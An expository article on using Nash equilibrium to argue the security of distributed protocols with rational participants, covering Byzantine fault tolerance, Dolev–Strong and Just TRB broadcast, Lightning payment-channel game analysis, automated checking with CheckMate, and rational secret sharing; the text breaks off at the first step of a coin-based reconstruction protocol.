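# Nash equilibrium as a security argument for distributed protocols with rational participants

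## Rational participants and the claim an equilibrium argument makes

A distributed protocol is a set of rules by which separate computers, linked only by messages, do a job together. They may agree on the order of payments, keep backup copies of one another's files, or compute a result from inputs that their owners want to keep private. The rules tell each participant what to send and do at each step, given what it has received so far. Since no one controls all the machines, the designer has to show that the job still gets done when some participants ignore the rules. Most designers do this by assuming a limit on how many will. In an equilibrium argument, the designer instead tries to show that the protocol is what game theory calls a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by breaking the rules while the others follow them.

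### Threshold security

The usual security claim is that a protocol works as long as fewer than a stated fraction of its participants, often a third or a half, are Byzantine, meaning that they may behave in any way. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), which describes the participants as generals around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The paper proves that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals when messages are unsigned.

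The smallest case, with a commander, two lieutenants and one traitor among the three, shows why. Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but the second lieutenant lies and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because loyal lieutenants have to obey a loyal commander. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second truthfully tells the first what he heard. The first lieutenant receives the same messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, the second retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants follow different orders.

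The same fraction appears in a counting argument behind many of the protocols that run today's cryptocurrencies. *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which 3f + 1 validators vote on which transactions enter a shared ledger, and a block of transactions becomes final once 2f + 1 of them have signed it. Any two sets of 2f + 1 signers share at least f + 1 validators. If at most f validators are Byzantine, at least one of those shared validators follows the rules and never signs two conflicting blocks, so two conflicting blocks can't both become final. With 100 validators, for example, a block needs 67 signatures, and any two sets of 67 signers share at least 34 validators. At most 33 of these can be Byzantine, so at least one follows the rules.

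An engineer can often justify a bound on the number of faulty machines, because disks fail and operators make mistakes for unrelated reasons. A bound on the number of participants who deviate for profit is harder to justify. If one validator can earn more by signing twice, the others probably can too, and each can change the software it runs. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) calls a bound on faults "not tenable" where all nodes may benefit from selfish behaviour. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern, 2011) cites figures for the early file-sharing network Gnutella, where almost 70 per cent of users shared no files and the top 1 per cent of hosts supplied nearly half of the responses. A fault bound of a third or a half would not have covered that many defectors.

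### Honest, rational and Byzantine participants

The literature on incentives therefore divides participants into three kinds. An honest participant follows the protocol even when deviating would give it a higher payoff. Aiyer and colleagues call such participants "altruistic", but Abraham and colleagues think "obedient" fits better, since most of them just do as the software suggests. BitTorrent users who keep uploading after their own download has finished are an example. A rational participant follows the protocol only if no available deviation gives it a higher payoff. If a deviation would give it the same payoff, it still follows the protocol, which Aiyer and colleagues justify on the grounds that any deviation takes effort.

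A Byzantine participant may do anything, including harm itself. Its machine may be faulty, an intruder may control the machine, or its owner may want something the analyst has left out. Whether a participant counts as rational or Byzantine therefore depends on the payoffs in the analysis. A competitor who spends money to halt a backup service is rational given its own goals, but an analyst who counts only storage received minus storage provided must classify it as Byzantine.

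A designer who assumes that participants are rational rather than honest no longer has to trust anyone to follow the protocol, but gives up protection against an attacker willing to lose money. Neither assumption gives a strictly stronger security claim, and Katz's survey *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography* (2008) calls the two viewpoints "incomparable".

### The definition, and two nodes that forward messages

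A strategy is a complete plan: it fixes what a participant does in every situation that it can tell apart from others. Halpern (2002), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, points out that a protocol is essentially the same thing, a function from what a participant has seen so far to its next action. The protocol under study is then one strategy among many, and a deviation is any of the rest. The payoff $u_i$ is the number that the analysis assigns to an outcome for participant $i$, or the average of such numbers where chance plays a part. A best response is a strategy that gives $i$ the highest payoff against fixed strategies of the others. Write $\sigma_i$ for the strategy that the protocol prescribes to $i$ and $\sigma_{-i}$ for the prescribed strategies of everyone else. The protocol is a Nash equilibrium if

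$$u_i(\tau_i, \sigma_{-i}) \le u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})$$

for every participant $i$ and every strategy $\tau_i$ open to it. In words, deviating while the others comply never pays more than complying along with them. The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, if players may randomise. His theorem gives a protocol designer little comfort, because the equilibrium that exists need not be the protocol.

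In a simple example, two nodes each need the other to forward a message, and each chooses whether to forward or drop the one it receives. ("Node" here covers both the machine and the person who decides what it runs.) Forwarding lowers the forwarder's payoff by $c$ and raises the other node's by $b$, where $b > c > 0$. Felegyhazi and Hubaux (2006), in *Game Theory in Wireless Networks*, call this the Forwarder's Dilemma and set $b$ to 1. In each cell below, node 1's payoff comes first.

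| | Node 2 forwards | Node 2 drops |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 forwards | b − c, b − c | −c, b |
| Node 1 drops | b, −c | 0, 0 |

Whatever node 2 does, node 1's payoff is $c$ higher if it drops, and the same is true for node 2. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to drop, although each would be better off by $b - c$ if both forwarded. A protocol with the rule "forward what you receive", which works perfectly among honest nodes, therefore fails completely when the nodes are rational.

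Now suppose the protocol imposes a penalty $p$ on a node whenever it drops a message. If the other node forwards, dropping yields $b - p$ and forwarding yields $b - c$. If the other node drops, dropping yields $-p$ and forwarding yields $-c$. In both cases forwarding is better by $p - c$, so if $p$ exceeds $c$, mutual forwarding is the only equilibrium. If $p$ equals $c$, all four combinations are equilibria, including the one in which both nodes drop.

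Theorems of this form still appear in new protocols. *SettleFL* (2026) is a scheme for paying people who jointly train a machine-learning model, and its security theorem states that honest behaviour is a Nash equilibrium when parameters are "set properly". This requires only that the penalty on a cheating aggregator, the party that combines the participants' work, exceed the transaction fee a participant pays.

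Imposing the penalty is harder than specifying it. If only a quarter of drops are detected, a node compares an expected penalty of $p/4$ with the cost $c$, so the penalty must be more than four times the cost. Drops are also hard to prove. A node that signs two contradictory messages leaves evidence of its fault, but a message that never arrived leaves no such evidence. If the receiver accuses the sender and the sender denies it, a third party can hardly tell which of them is at fault, as Aiyer and colleagues observe. In their backup system, each node simply refuses service to a neighbour that has not sent it an expected message.

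### The premises

An equilibrium argument for a protocol is a conditional. It runs: no participant gains by deviating, and rational participants therefore follow the protocol, if

1. the payoffs in the analysis match what participants want;
2. the listed actions include everything that a participant can do;
3. participants know enough to see that complying is their best course;
4. each of them acts alone;
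5. the others comply;
6. nothing outside the game pays for a deviation.

Even then, a second proof has to show that the protocol is safe and live when participants follow it, meaning that correct parties never accept conflicting results and valid requests eventually go through. This second proof is ordinary distributed computing. The six premises are needed for the earlier step, which infers what participants do from what they want, and different parts of the protocol's security depend on different premises.

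Whether the inequality holds depends on how payoffs are defined. *Slow and Steady* (2026) lists several measures used for blockchain protocols, including a participant's total reward, its reward minus costs, and its share of all rewards paid out. Suppose a validator earns 10 coins out of 100, and some deviation would leave it with 9 out of 60. The deviation would lower its total reward but raise its share from 10 to 15 per cent, so the protocol is not an equilibrium if payoffs are measured by share. Katz considers the assumption that participants know one another's payoffs "rather strong" and would prefer to do without it.

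An equilibrium protects against an attack only if the game's list of actions includes that attack. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, define the game to include all possible deviations from the protocol, which is the right standard but hard to meet. The two-node game doesn't meet it because it omits the option of leaving the network. Mutual forwarding is an equilibrium whenever $p$ exceeds $c$, regardless of the benefit $b$. With $b = 1$, $c = 2$ and $p = 3$, it is still an equilibrium even though each node loses 1, and a node that could leave would do so.

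Omissions in real protocols are less obvious. *Timing Games in Responsive Consensus Protocols* (2025) deals with validators who delay a block to earn more from the transactions they put in it. An analyst who models what validators send but not when they send it will miss this. Azouvi and Hicks (2019) recount in their survey *SoK* that an early analysis of Bitcoin found an equilibrium in which all miners follow the standard software, and that later work cast doubt on it with a deviation the model did not include.

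Whether participants play the prescribed strategies depends on what they know and can compute. Nash equilibrium assumes that they all know the structure of the game, including every possible move and every player, as Halpern (2008) stresses in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. It also ignores the time and effort that computation takes. Halpern's example is a game in which you may say whether a long number is prime, winning $10 if you are right and losing $10 if you are wrong, or take $1 and say nothing. The only equilibrium is to give the right answer, yet most people shown a long enough number would take the dollar. The difficulty of computation can also help a protocol, since finding a profitable deviation takes computation too, and many people will keep the default software rather than look for one.

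The equilibrium argument excludes cartels only by assuming that participants act alone, because the inequality changes one strategy at a time. With $b = 1$, $c = 2$ and $p = 3$ as before, suppose that the penalty applies only when a neighbour reports a dropped message. As long as neighbours report, a lone defector does worse than a node that complies. But if two nodes agree to drop everything and report nothing, each gets 0 instead of −1. Aiyer and colleagues deal with collusion by classing colluding nodes as Byzantine, and their system tolerates at most (n − 2)/3 Byzantine nodes among n. Their approach therefore still needs a threshold, because incentives deter only the nodes that act alone, and the number of colluding and other Byzantine nodes must stay within that limit.

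Whether an equilibrium survives breakdowns and sabotage depends on how much it relies on the premise that the others comply. In the two-node game with a penalty above $c$, forwarding is best whatever the other node does, which is more than Nash equilibrium requires. In a second game from Felegyhazi and Hubaux, a packet must pass through two nodes in turn, and each earns 1 if it arrives. If the second node forwards, the first gets $1 - c$ by forwarding and nothing by dropping, so it forwards. If the second node has crashed, forwarding only costs the first node $c$, so its best response is to drop. It is an equilibrium for both nodes to forward, and also for both to drop. Abraham and colleagues similarly observe that in protocols where messages cost something and nobody achieves anything alone, universal silence is always an equilibrium.

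How large the penalties must be depends on what outsiders might pay. If someone offers node 1 a bribe $r$ to drop the message, dropping yields $b - p + r$, so node 1 gains by dropping whenever the bribe exceeds $p - c$. With $c = 1$ and $p = 3$, any bribe above 2 is enough. The designer can raise $p$ to offset a bribe, but only if the size of the bribe is known. Avarikioti and colleagues count bribes as part of a validator's payoff, and they observe that in a ledger that keeps running, the gain from spending the same coins twice has no natural bound. A fixed deposit therefore cannot deter every such attack.

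### Origins

Economists studied coalitions of deviators long before computer scientists did. In 1959 Robert Aumann defined a strong equilibrium, which Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, paraphrase as one where no coalition has a deviation that makes all its members strictly better off. Cryptographers and game theorists then worked on closely related problems for some two decades with hardly any contact. In 2004 Halpern and Teague asked whether rational people who each hold a piece of a secret would pool the pieces, and a year later Aiyer and colleagues, with a backup service in mind, put Byzantine, altruistic and rational nodes into one model. Cryptocurrencies, beginning with Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* paper (2008), built payments to participants into the protocol itself, so that incentives could be measured in money. Avarikioti and colleagues now analyse ledgers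 on which no validator is honest, up to a third are Byzantine and all the others can be bribed. They still need one honest party, a computer that stores past certificates and provides them on request but has no stake or vote.

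## Writing a protocol as a game and checking every deviation

To show that no node gains by deviating, an analyst must write the protocol as a game with explicit payoffs and then rule out every other strategy a node could follow, of which there are usually infinitely many. Clement, Li and colleagues work through one case in full in *BAR Primer* (2008). ("BAR" stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational.) They take a protocol that works whatever its Byzantine nodes do, show that rational nodes would break it, and build a replacement that is an equilibrium.

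### The Dolev–Strong protocol

In terminating reliable broadcast, one node, the leader, sends a value to the others, and all of them must settle on the same result even if the leader tells them different things. Replicated servers need this to process requests in the same order, so they run one broadcast after another. Clement and colleagues study an endless sequence of broadcasts in which the nodes take turns to lead. At the end of each broadcast a node "delivers" a result, which is either a value or the verdict "sender faulty". Four conditions must hold every time:

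1. Validity: if a non-Byzantine leader sends a value, no non-Byzantine node delivers anything else.
2. Integrity: a non-Byzantine node delivers only one result, and if that result is a value, the leader sent it.
3. Agreement: no two non-Byzantine nodes deliver different results.
4. Termination: every non-Byzantine node eventually delivers something.

Dolev and Strong published the classic solution in 1983. It assumes that nobody can forge a signature and that every message arrives within its round. Signatures also remove the one-third limit that Lamport and colleagues proved for unsigned messages. If up to f of the n nodes may be Byzantine, a broadcast takes f + 1 rounds:

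1. In round 1, the leader signs its value and sends it to everyone.
2. A node that receives a new value records it. In the next round it adds its own signature and relays the message to every node that has not yet signed. A message that arrives in round i counts only if it carries i different signatures, starting with the leader's.
3. After round f + 1, a node that has recorded exactly one value delivers it. Any other node delivers "sender faulty".

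A node relays at most two values per broadcast, because two values with the leader's signature already prove that the leader cheated.

The extra rounds prevent a value from reaching only some of the nodes. Suppose f = 2 and a non-Byzantine node first sees a value in round 3, when it is too late to relay it. The message carries three signatures, so at least one signer is not Byzantine, and that signer relayed the value to everyone else by round 3. All non-Byzantine nodes therefore end up with the same single value, no value, or two values, and in each case they deliver the same result.

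### Payoffs and pessimism

Clement and colleagues model this as a game in which a node gains g from each broadcast that satisfies integrity, agreement and termination. The leader gains a further β if validity also holds, because the nodes then deliver the value it proposed. If integrity, agreement or termination fails, nobody gains anything. Each message costs its sender something, and longer messages cost more. A node's payoff is its average gain minus its average cost per broadcast, over the endless sequence of broadcasts.

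That payoff depends on which nodes are Byzantine and what they do, and a rational node knows neither. Clement and colleagues assume that it expects the worst. If σ is the strategy of every node and B is a set of up to f Byzantine nodes, which play τ instead, node p compares strategies by

$$\bar u_p(\sigma)=\min_{|B|\le f}\;\min_{\tau_B}\;u_p(\sigma_{-B},\tau_B).$$

The protocol is an equilibrium if no node can raise this worst-case payoff by deviating alone. *A Theory of BAR Games*, an earlier report on the same work by Clement, Napper and colleagues, also covers nodes that weight the possibilities by their probability. Profitable deviations are harder to find under the worst-case assumption, because a node rejects any shortcut that could make the broadcast fail under some Byzantine behaviour.

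### The lazy strategy

Such a shortcut does exist. In a system of seven nodes, of which up to two may be Byzantine, a leader that follows the rules gets the value to every node in round 1. Each of the six other nodes still relays it to the five that have not signed. A lazy node only makes sure that f + 1 = 3 other nodes have the value. It knows that the leader has it, so it relays the value to only two others. A lazy leader sends the value to three nodes instead of six.

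This is safe if the others comply. At most two of the three nodes are Byzantine, so at least one will pass the value on to everyone. The last round leaves no time for that, so the lazy node relays to everyone in that round. All four conditions hold whatever the Byzantine nodes do, and the lazy node gains as much as a compliant one. Over seven broadcasts with leaders that follow the rules, it sends 6 × 2 + 3 = 15 messages, while a compliant node sends 6 × 5 + 6 = 36. Under a Byzantine leader, it sends no more messages than a compliant node. Since at least five leaders in every seven are not Byzantine, the lazy node does better even in its worst case, so Dolev–Strong is not an equilibrium.

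Every other rational node can make the same calculation. Suppose they all turn lazy. Call the leader L, the two Byzantine nodes X and Y, and one of the remaining four P.

1. In round 1, L sends its value to three nodes, which happen to be P, X and Y.
2. In round 2, P has seen only L's signature, so it relays the value to two more nodes and picks X and Y. The Byzantine nodes stay silent.
3. In round 3, no rational node has anything new to relay. L and P deliver the value. The other three have never heard of it and deliver "sender faulty".

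Agreement has failed, so no one gains from the broadcast. This happens in about 12 per cent of the broadcasts that a rational node leads, even if lazy nodes pick their recipients at random and X and Y only keep quiet. The leader reaches one, two or three of the other four rational nodes with probability 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In those three cases, the relays in round 2 miss all the remaining rational nodes with probability 0.1, 0.09 and 0.216.

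Clement and colleagues remark that people had often claimed that rational nodes could break Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols, but that nobody had documented a sequence of events in which this happens. Their example depends on sending messages lowering a node's utility. If it doesn't, a node gains nothing by skipping messages, and *A Theory of BAR Games* shows that Dolev–Strong is then an equilibrium. An analyst who counted only the outcome of the broadcast, and not the effort of sending messages, would therefore have judged the protocol safe.

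### Just TRB

A node can gain by shirking because sending fewer messages uses fewer resources, the other nodes can't tell whether a silent node is shirking or had nothing to relay, and a node that sends less isn't punished. Clement and colleagues designed a new protocol, Just TRB, to change all three conditions.

In Just TRB, every node sends every other node exactly two value messages per broadcast. A node that has recorded fewer than two values sends dummy messages in the last round to reach two. Sending a dummy takes as many resources as sending a real message, so a node gains nothing by sending dummies in place of values. Because the pattern is fixed, nodes can always detect a missing message. A node that detects one permanently stops sending messages to the node that omitted it, which Clement and colleagues call shunning.

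Shunning alone would not be enough, because some nodes might benefit from it. A node with six neighbours could stop writing to one of them, which would then stop writing back, and still receive every value through the other five. This would save it two messages per broadcast. Penance messages remove this saving. Suppose node p stops sending to q, and q shuns it. When q's turn to lead comes, q sends p nothing, so p has no value to relay in round 2. The protocol then requires p to send a long filler message to each of its remaining friends in the last round, every time q leads. The friends know the message is due because they saw no relay from p in round 2. If it doesn't arrive, or is too short, they shun p as well.

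The length of the penance message has to be right. Let γ be the cost of a value message, and call a leader that has left a node out that node's enemy. A penance message from a node with t enemies costs

$$\kappa_t=\frac{(n-t)(t-1)\,\kappa_{t-1}+2n\gamma}{t\,(n-t-1)},\qquad \kappa_0=0.$$

The numerator is the total cost to a node with t − 1 enemies, over n broadcasts, of its penance messages and of the friend it is about to lose. The denominator is the number of penance messages it will have to send afterwards. With n = 7 and γ = 1, a penance message costs 14/5 = 2.8 with one enemy and (5 × 2.8 + 14)/8 = 3.5 with two.

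Over seven broadcasts, in which each node leads once, a node with x friends and y enemies pays

$$C(x,y)=x\,(y\,\kappa_y+2n\gamma).$$

| Friends | Enemies | Value messages | Penance messages | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 × 14 = 84 | 0 | 84 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 × 14 = 70 | 5 × 2.8 = 14 | 84 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 × 14 = 56 | 4 × 2 × 3.5 = 28 | 84 |

Dropping a friend therefore saves nothing. Solving the formula for penance shows why: it gives κ = 2nγ/(n − 1 − t), which is the full cost of one friend over n broadcasts divided by the number of friends that remain. The total stays at 84 as a node drops friends, even when it has only one friend and five enemies.

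This protection requires much more communication. A compliant node's load is 84 every seven broadcasts, against 36 in Dolev–Strong with rule-following leaders, if all value messages add the same load. Innocent nodes have to send penance messages too, since a Byzantine leader can leave out any node it likes. The formula also leaves no margin. A node that drops a friend saves nothing but need not lose anything either, so it complies only because the model assumes that indifferent nodes comply. *A Theory of BAR Games* leaves storage and computation for later work, and even a small saving on either could make dropping a friend worthwhile. A designer could add a margin by making the penance messages longer, but that would increase the load on nodes that Byzantine leaders had left out.

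### Covering every deviation

A node can deviate from Just TRB in endless ways, such as skipping a single dummy message in the twelfth broadcast or shunning half the network whenever it leads. Clement and colleagues reduce these to a handful of cases. Shunning is permanent, so a node can lose friends and gain enemies but never the reverse, and at some point both numbers stop changing. Because the payoff is an average over an endless sequence, what happened before that point doesn't affect it. The same bound on payoff therefore applies to any two deviations that leave a node with the same numbers of friends and enemies.

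The proof then compares the minimum payoff from compliance with the maximum payoff from a deviation. A compliant node keeps at least the n − f − 1 other non-Byzantine nodes as friends. In n broadcasts it gains β + ng and loses at most C(n − f − 1, f).

Clement and colleagues consider what happens to a deviating node when the Byzantine nodes are "spiteful", meaning that they shun the deviator but follow the protocol towards everyone else. The deviator's worst case is at least this bad. It has at least f enemies, and as long as it has any friends, its cost is at least C(n − f − 1, f). Its gain is at most β + ng, the most that any broadcast offers. So no deviation that leaves a node with a friend is better for it than complying.

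That leaves the node with no friends, which sends nothing and pays nothing. It doesn't learn the other leaders' values, so it can't deliver the same results as they do. Once every n broadcasts, however, it leads. Having received no value from it, everyone else delivers "sender faulty", and by doing the same it collects g. Compliance is at least as good if β + ng − C(n − f − 1, f) is no smaller than g, which gives the condition in the theorem:

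$$\beta+(n-1)\,g\;\ge\;C(n-f-1,f).$$

With seven nodes, two of them Byzantine, β + 6g must be at least 84 message costs. If leaders get no bonus, a successful broadcast must be worth at least 14 message costs to each node. Unlike in the two-node forwarding game, nodes can deviate by leaving, and the theorem gives the threshold below which they would do so.

The proof assumes that the sequence of broadcasts never ends, so every node always has future broadcasts to lose. It also assumes that messages always arrive, whereas on a real network a single lost packet could make two compliant nodes shun each other for ever. It does not establish whether a node would carry out a threat that lowers its own payoff, and it covers only nodes that deviate alone. A node judges a neighbour only by what that neighbour sends it, so two nodes that trust each other could agree to skip the dummies between them.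 With rule-following leaders, each would save seven message costs every seven broadcasts without any other node noticing.

### Payment channels

Clement and colleagues could group deviations because their game repeats. Many payment protocols run only once and give each party a few moves, so an analyst can draw the whole game as a tree. *Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols* (Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues, 2021) does this for the Lightning Network, which lets people pay each other in bitcoin without recording each payment on the Bitcoin ledger.

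Two people, A and B, put coins into a joint account called a channel, then change how the coins are split by exchanging signed messages. To close the channel, they can sign a final split together, or one of them can publish the latest split alone and wait for the money. A could cheat by publishing an older split under which A owned more. B can then take everything in the channel while A waits, but has to pay a transaction fee to do so.

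In the tree, each branching point belongs to the player whose turn it is, and each end point lists what the players get. Rain and colleagues count the money a player receives minus the money due to that player, plus tiny amounts for conveniences such as not having to wait. They then ask whether the course of play that the protocol intends has three properties:

- Weak immunity: a player who follows the protocol never ends up below zero, whatever the others do.
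- Collusion resilience: no group, short of all the players together, can raise the sum of its members' payoffs by deviating.
- Practicality: complying is best for each player at every point along the way, if everyone acts selfishly from there on. Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium.

Weak immunity covers Byzantine players, while collusion resilience and practicality cover rational ones.

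Rain and colleagues prove that players who follow the protocol for closing a channel can't lose money as long as each has at least the fee in the channel. In their example, the channel holds 10 coins, initially split 5 to 5, and the fee is 2. Each split lists A's share first, and B's payoffs below are relative to the split that is currently correct.

| Correct split | Old split A publishes | B's payoff if B punishes | B's payoff if B ignores it |
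|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | 5, 5 | +1 | −2 |
| 1.8, 8.2 | 3, 7 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| 1, 9 | 1.8, 8.2 | −1 | −0.8 |

When the correct split is 3 coins for A and 7 for B, punishing a dishonest close earns B a coin and costs A all 3, so A has every reason to close honestly. At 1.8 to 8.2, B would still punish, so a rational A still doesn't cheat. But punishing would leave B with 0.2 coins less than an honest close, so an A willing to lose 1.8 coins can hurt B, and weak immunity no longer holds. At 1 to 9, the incentives fail too. A publishes the split of 1.8 to 8.2, B loses less by accepting it than by punishing, and A keeps 0.8 coins that belong to B. Rain and colleagues conclude that a rational party should never let the other's balance fall below the fee.

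People who don't share a channel can pay each other through intermediaries, but here the intended play fails outright. Suppose A pays B an amount m through three intermediaries, each of whom is due a fee. B first picks a secret. Each player except B then locks a payment for the next player, who can claim it only by revealing that secret. B claims the last payment, which reveals the secret to the third intermediary, who uses it to claim from the second, and so on back to A.

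In the Wormhole attack, which was already known, the third intermediary passes the secret directly to the first. The first claims m plus three fees from A, while the second gets nothing for locking up its money. The two colluders share three fees instead of two. Collusion resilience detects the attack because it adds up the colluders' payoffs. A test that requires every colluder to gain separately would miss it, because the third intermediary has paid B and claimed nothing back, so its own payoff is a loss of m.

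Weak immunity also fails, because any player can refuse to continue and leave the others' money locked until a deadline passes. Rain and colleagues also model Fulgor, a routing protocol that gives each step its own secret. Fulgor prevents the Wormhole attack but still lets players lock up one another's money.

An earlier game model of Lightning showed neither problem. According to Rain and colleagues, it left out the fees and, when modeling how a channel closes, the option of publishing an old split.

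### Checking by machine

Rain and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand, which soon becomes impractical as games grow. *CheckMate* (Brugger, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a simplified closing game. A has three options at the start and B has two at each of two later points, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations of strategies. The full closing game has about 16 trillion combinations.

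Their tool, CheckMate, avoids trying them one by one by turning the property into a formula. *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (2024) explains that the tool assigns each move a variable that is true if a player makes that move. It then builds a formula that has a solution exactly when the property holds, and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for solutions. Payoffs stay symbolic, with letters standing for balances, so a proof holds for every balance that meets the stated conditions. If the answer depends on which of two payoffs is larger, CheckMate splits the problem into cases.

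When a property fails, the tool produces an attack and, where possible, the weakest extra condition that would make the protocol secure. Brugger and colleagues added a fourth property, weaker immunity, which allows tiny losses such as the inconvenience of waiting but forbids any loss of money.

One formula for the whole tree becomes too large when a protocol has millions of possible positions. Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, therefore check parts of the tree separately and combine the results. For weak immunity, the new version of CheckMate records which players are safe in each part. For collusion resilience, it records which groups each part is safe against, and for practicality, the payoffs that selfish play could lead to. A yes or no for each part wouldn't be enough, as they show with a new company that considers entering a market. If it enters,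 the established company may start a price war in which both lose money, so the part of the game after entry is unsafe for the newcomer. But the whole game is safe if the intended play is to stay out, because a newcomer who follows it never reaches that part.

Bocevska and colleagues report these results for Lightning:

| Part of the protocol | Positions in the game | Weak immunity | Weaker immunity | Collusion resilience | Practicality |
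|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing alone | 221 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Closing together | 221 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Routing, 3 players | 21,688 | no | yes | no | no |
| Routing, 4 players | 144,342,306 | no | yes | no | no |

The results for closing agree with what Rain and colleagues proved by hand. In routing, players who follow the protocol can lose time but not money, while selfish players have reasons to deviate alone and in groups. The four-player game was too large for the 200 gigabytes of disk space set aside for it, so Bocevska and colleagues checked 1,440 parts of it as their script generated them and kept only the results.

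For three players, the new version finds every attack on practicality in about 5 minutes, compared with 50 minutes for the old one. But it is slower at proving that closing together is practical, taking 2.1 seconds instead of 0.3.

Software can check every move in the game tree, but people still have to specify those moves. Bocevska and colleagues hope to derive games automatically from a protocol's definition or code, but cannot yet do so. Their method also requires a finite game in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. This excludes Just TRB, where nodes send simultaneously and the broadcasts never end.

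Events outside the players' control are missing too. *Extending Game Theoretic Security of Blockchain* (Bocevska, 2025) mentions price fluctuations and exchange rates as examples. This matters for payment channels because Bitcoin's transaction fees rise and fall with demand. Suppose the fee in the example above rises from 2 to 4 coins while the correct split is 1.8 to 8.2. If A now publishes the old split of 3 to 7, B loses 2.2 by punishing A but only 1.2 by ignoring it, so a theft that the protocol deterred at the lower fee becomes profitable.

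## Payoffs and the last round: reconstructing a shared secret

Payment channels are secure only at some fee levels. Protocols for reconstructing a shared secret depend even more on payoffs, because the designer has to use them to set the rules, usually the probability that a given round is the real one. Participants in these protocols gain by learning the secret, and each may want the others not to learn it.

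### Shamir's scheme and what participants want

In 1979 Adi Shamir described a way to divide a secret number s among n participants so that any m of them can recover it, while m − 1 of them learn nothing. A dealer picks a random polynomial f of degree m − 1 with f(0) = s and gives participant i the value f(i) as its share.

When m = 2, the polynomial is a straight line. Suppose the secret is 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 13. The dealer picks f(x) = 5 + 2x and gives A, B and C the shares f(1) = 7, f(2) = 9 and f(3) = 11. Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the secret. One point alone reveals nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is a line through that point.

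To recover the secret, participants broadcast their shares, all at the same moment. The dealer signs the shares, so a participant can withhold its share but can't send a false one. This works if at least m participants are honest. Halpern and Teague ask what happens if they are all rational, and make three assumptions about the payoff of a participant i:

- U1: the payoff depends only on who learns the secret.
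- U2: i prefers any outcome in which it learns the secret to any outcome in which it doesn't.
- U3: if i learns the secret in both of two outcomes, or in neither, it prefers the one in which fewer others learn it.

U3 compares two outcomes only when every other participant who learns the secret in one also learns it in the other. A may therefore mind B learning the secret more than C learning it. In the examples below, a participant gets 10 if it alone learns the secret, 2 if everyone does and 0 if nobody does.

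### Why nobody sends a share

With three participants and m = 2, A's payoff depends as follows on what B and C do:

| Who else sends | A withholds | A sends |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody learns: 0 | Only B and C learn: below 0 |
| B | A and C learn: between 2 and 10 | All learn: 2 |
| B and C | All learn: 2 | All learn: 2 |

A never does worse by withholding its share, and sometimes does better. In the language of game theory, withholding weakly dominates sending.

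Yet all three sending is a Nash equilibrium. If B and C send, A gets 2 whatever it does, so it can't gain by deviating. The same is true whenever m is less than n, because the other n − 1 shares are enough to recover the secret. But A also loses nothing by withholding, and it does better by withholding if there is any chance that B or C won't send.

When m = n, sending no longer even ties with withholding. If B and C send and all three shares are necessary, A gets 10 by withholding and 2 by sending. Gordon and Katz (2006) point out in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* that what matters is how many participants turn up. If exactly m are present, sending is not an equilibrium, however many others hold shares. Here too, it is an equilibrium for everyone to withhold.

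### A known last round

Halpern and Teague prove that adding rounds, so that participants can punish anyone who holds back a share, doesn't help if everyone knows a limit on the number of rounds. Suppose the protocol ends by round 20. Sending a share in round 20 gains the sender nothing, because nobody moves afterwards, and it may help someone else learn the secret, so nobody sends one. Round 19 is then the last round in which anyone might send a share, and the same reasoning applies to it, then to round 18, and so on back to the start.

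This argument is called backward induction. Halpern and Teague extend it to protocols that compute a function of private inputs and to protocols for swapping secrets. All the secret-swapping protocols they could find had a known limit on their running time.

The formal proof is much harder than this sketch. It deletes strategies in stages, each time removing every strategy that another remaining strategy weakly dominates. To delete a strategy that sends a share in round 19, Halpern and Teague must show that the same strategy without the share survived the earlier deletions, and that the other players still have strategies against which silence does strictly better.

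Those deletions affect more than late senders. Suppose three shares are necessary, A and B have the secret, and C doesn't. A then does best to tell B this, because otherwise B might still send C something useful. Strategies in which A does not tell B are deleted too. Halpern and Teague worked out almost completely which strategies are deleted at which stage, with special cases for three and four participants. Their result depends on using weak dominance as the test and does not hold for some other refinements of Nash equilibrium.

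### Coins that hide the last round

Backward induction works only if participants know in advance which round is last. Halpern and Teague therefore make the ending random. In a simple version for three participants, where all three shares are needed, each participant tosses a fair coin and sends its share if the coin lands heads. Each must then reveal its coin. If all three have learned the secret, or someone with heads failed to send, the protocol stops. Otherwise the dealer issues fresh shares of the same secret and they try again.

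Suppose A tosses heads and withholds its share. With probability 1/4 the other two also have heads, and A alone learns the secret. Otherwise A learns nothing, the others discover the cheating, and the protocol stops. A therefore does better by cheating, which yields 10/4 = 2.5 on average, than by complying, which yields 2. The designer can fix this by making heads less likely. If p is the probability of heads, cheating yields 10p² on average, which is below 2 when p is less than about 0.447.

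Another problem remains with a biased coin, even if everyone complies. If exactly two coins land heads, the participant with tails receives two shares, adds its own and learns the secret alone. It then has no reason to continue. With fair coins, this happens with probability 3/8 in each attempt, while all three learn the secret together with probability only 1/8. The ratio between these probabilities grows as heads becomes less likely.

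Halpern and Teague repair the protocol with the exclusive-or of the three coins, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Each attempt now goes as follows:

1. The dealer gives each participant a signed share.
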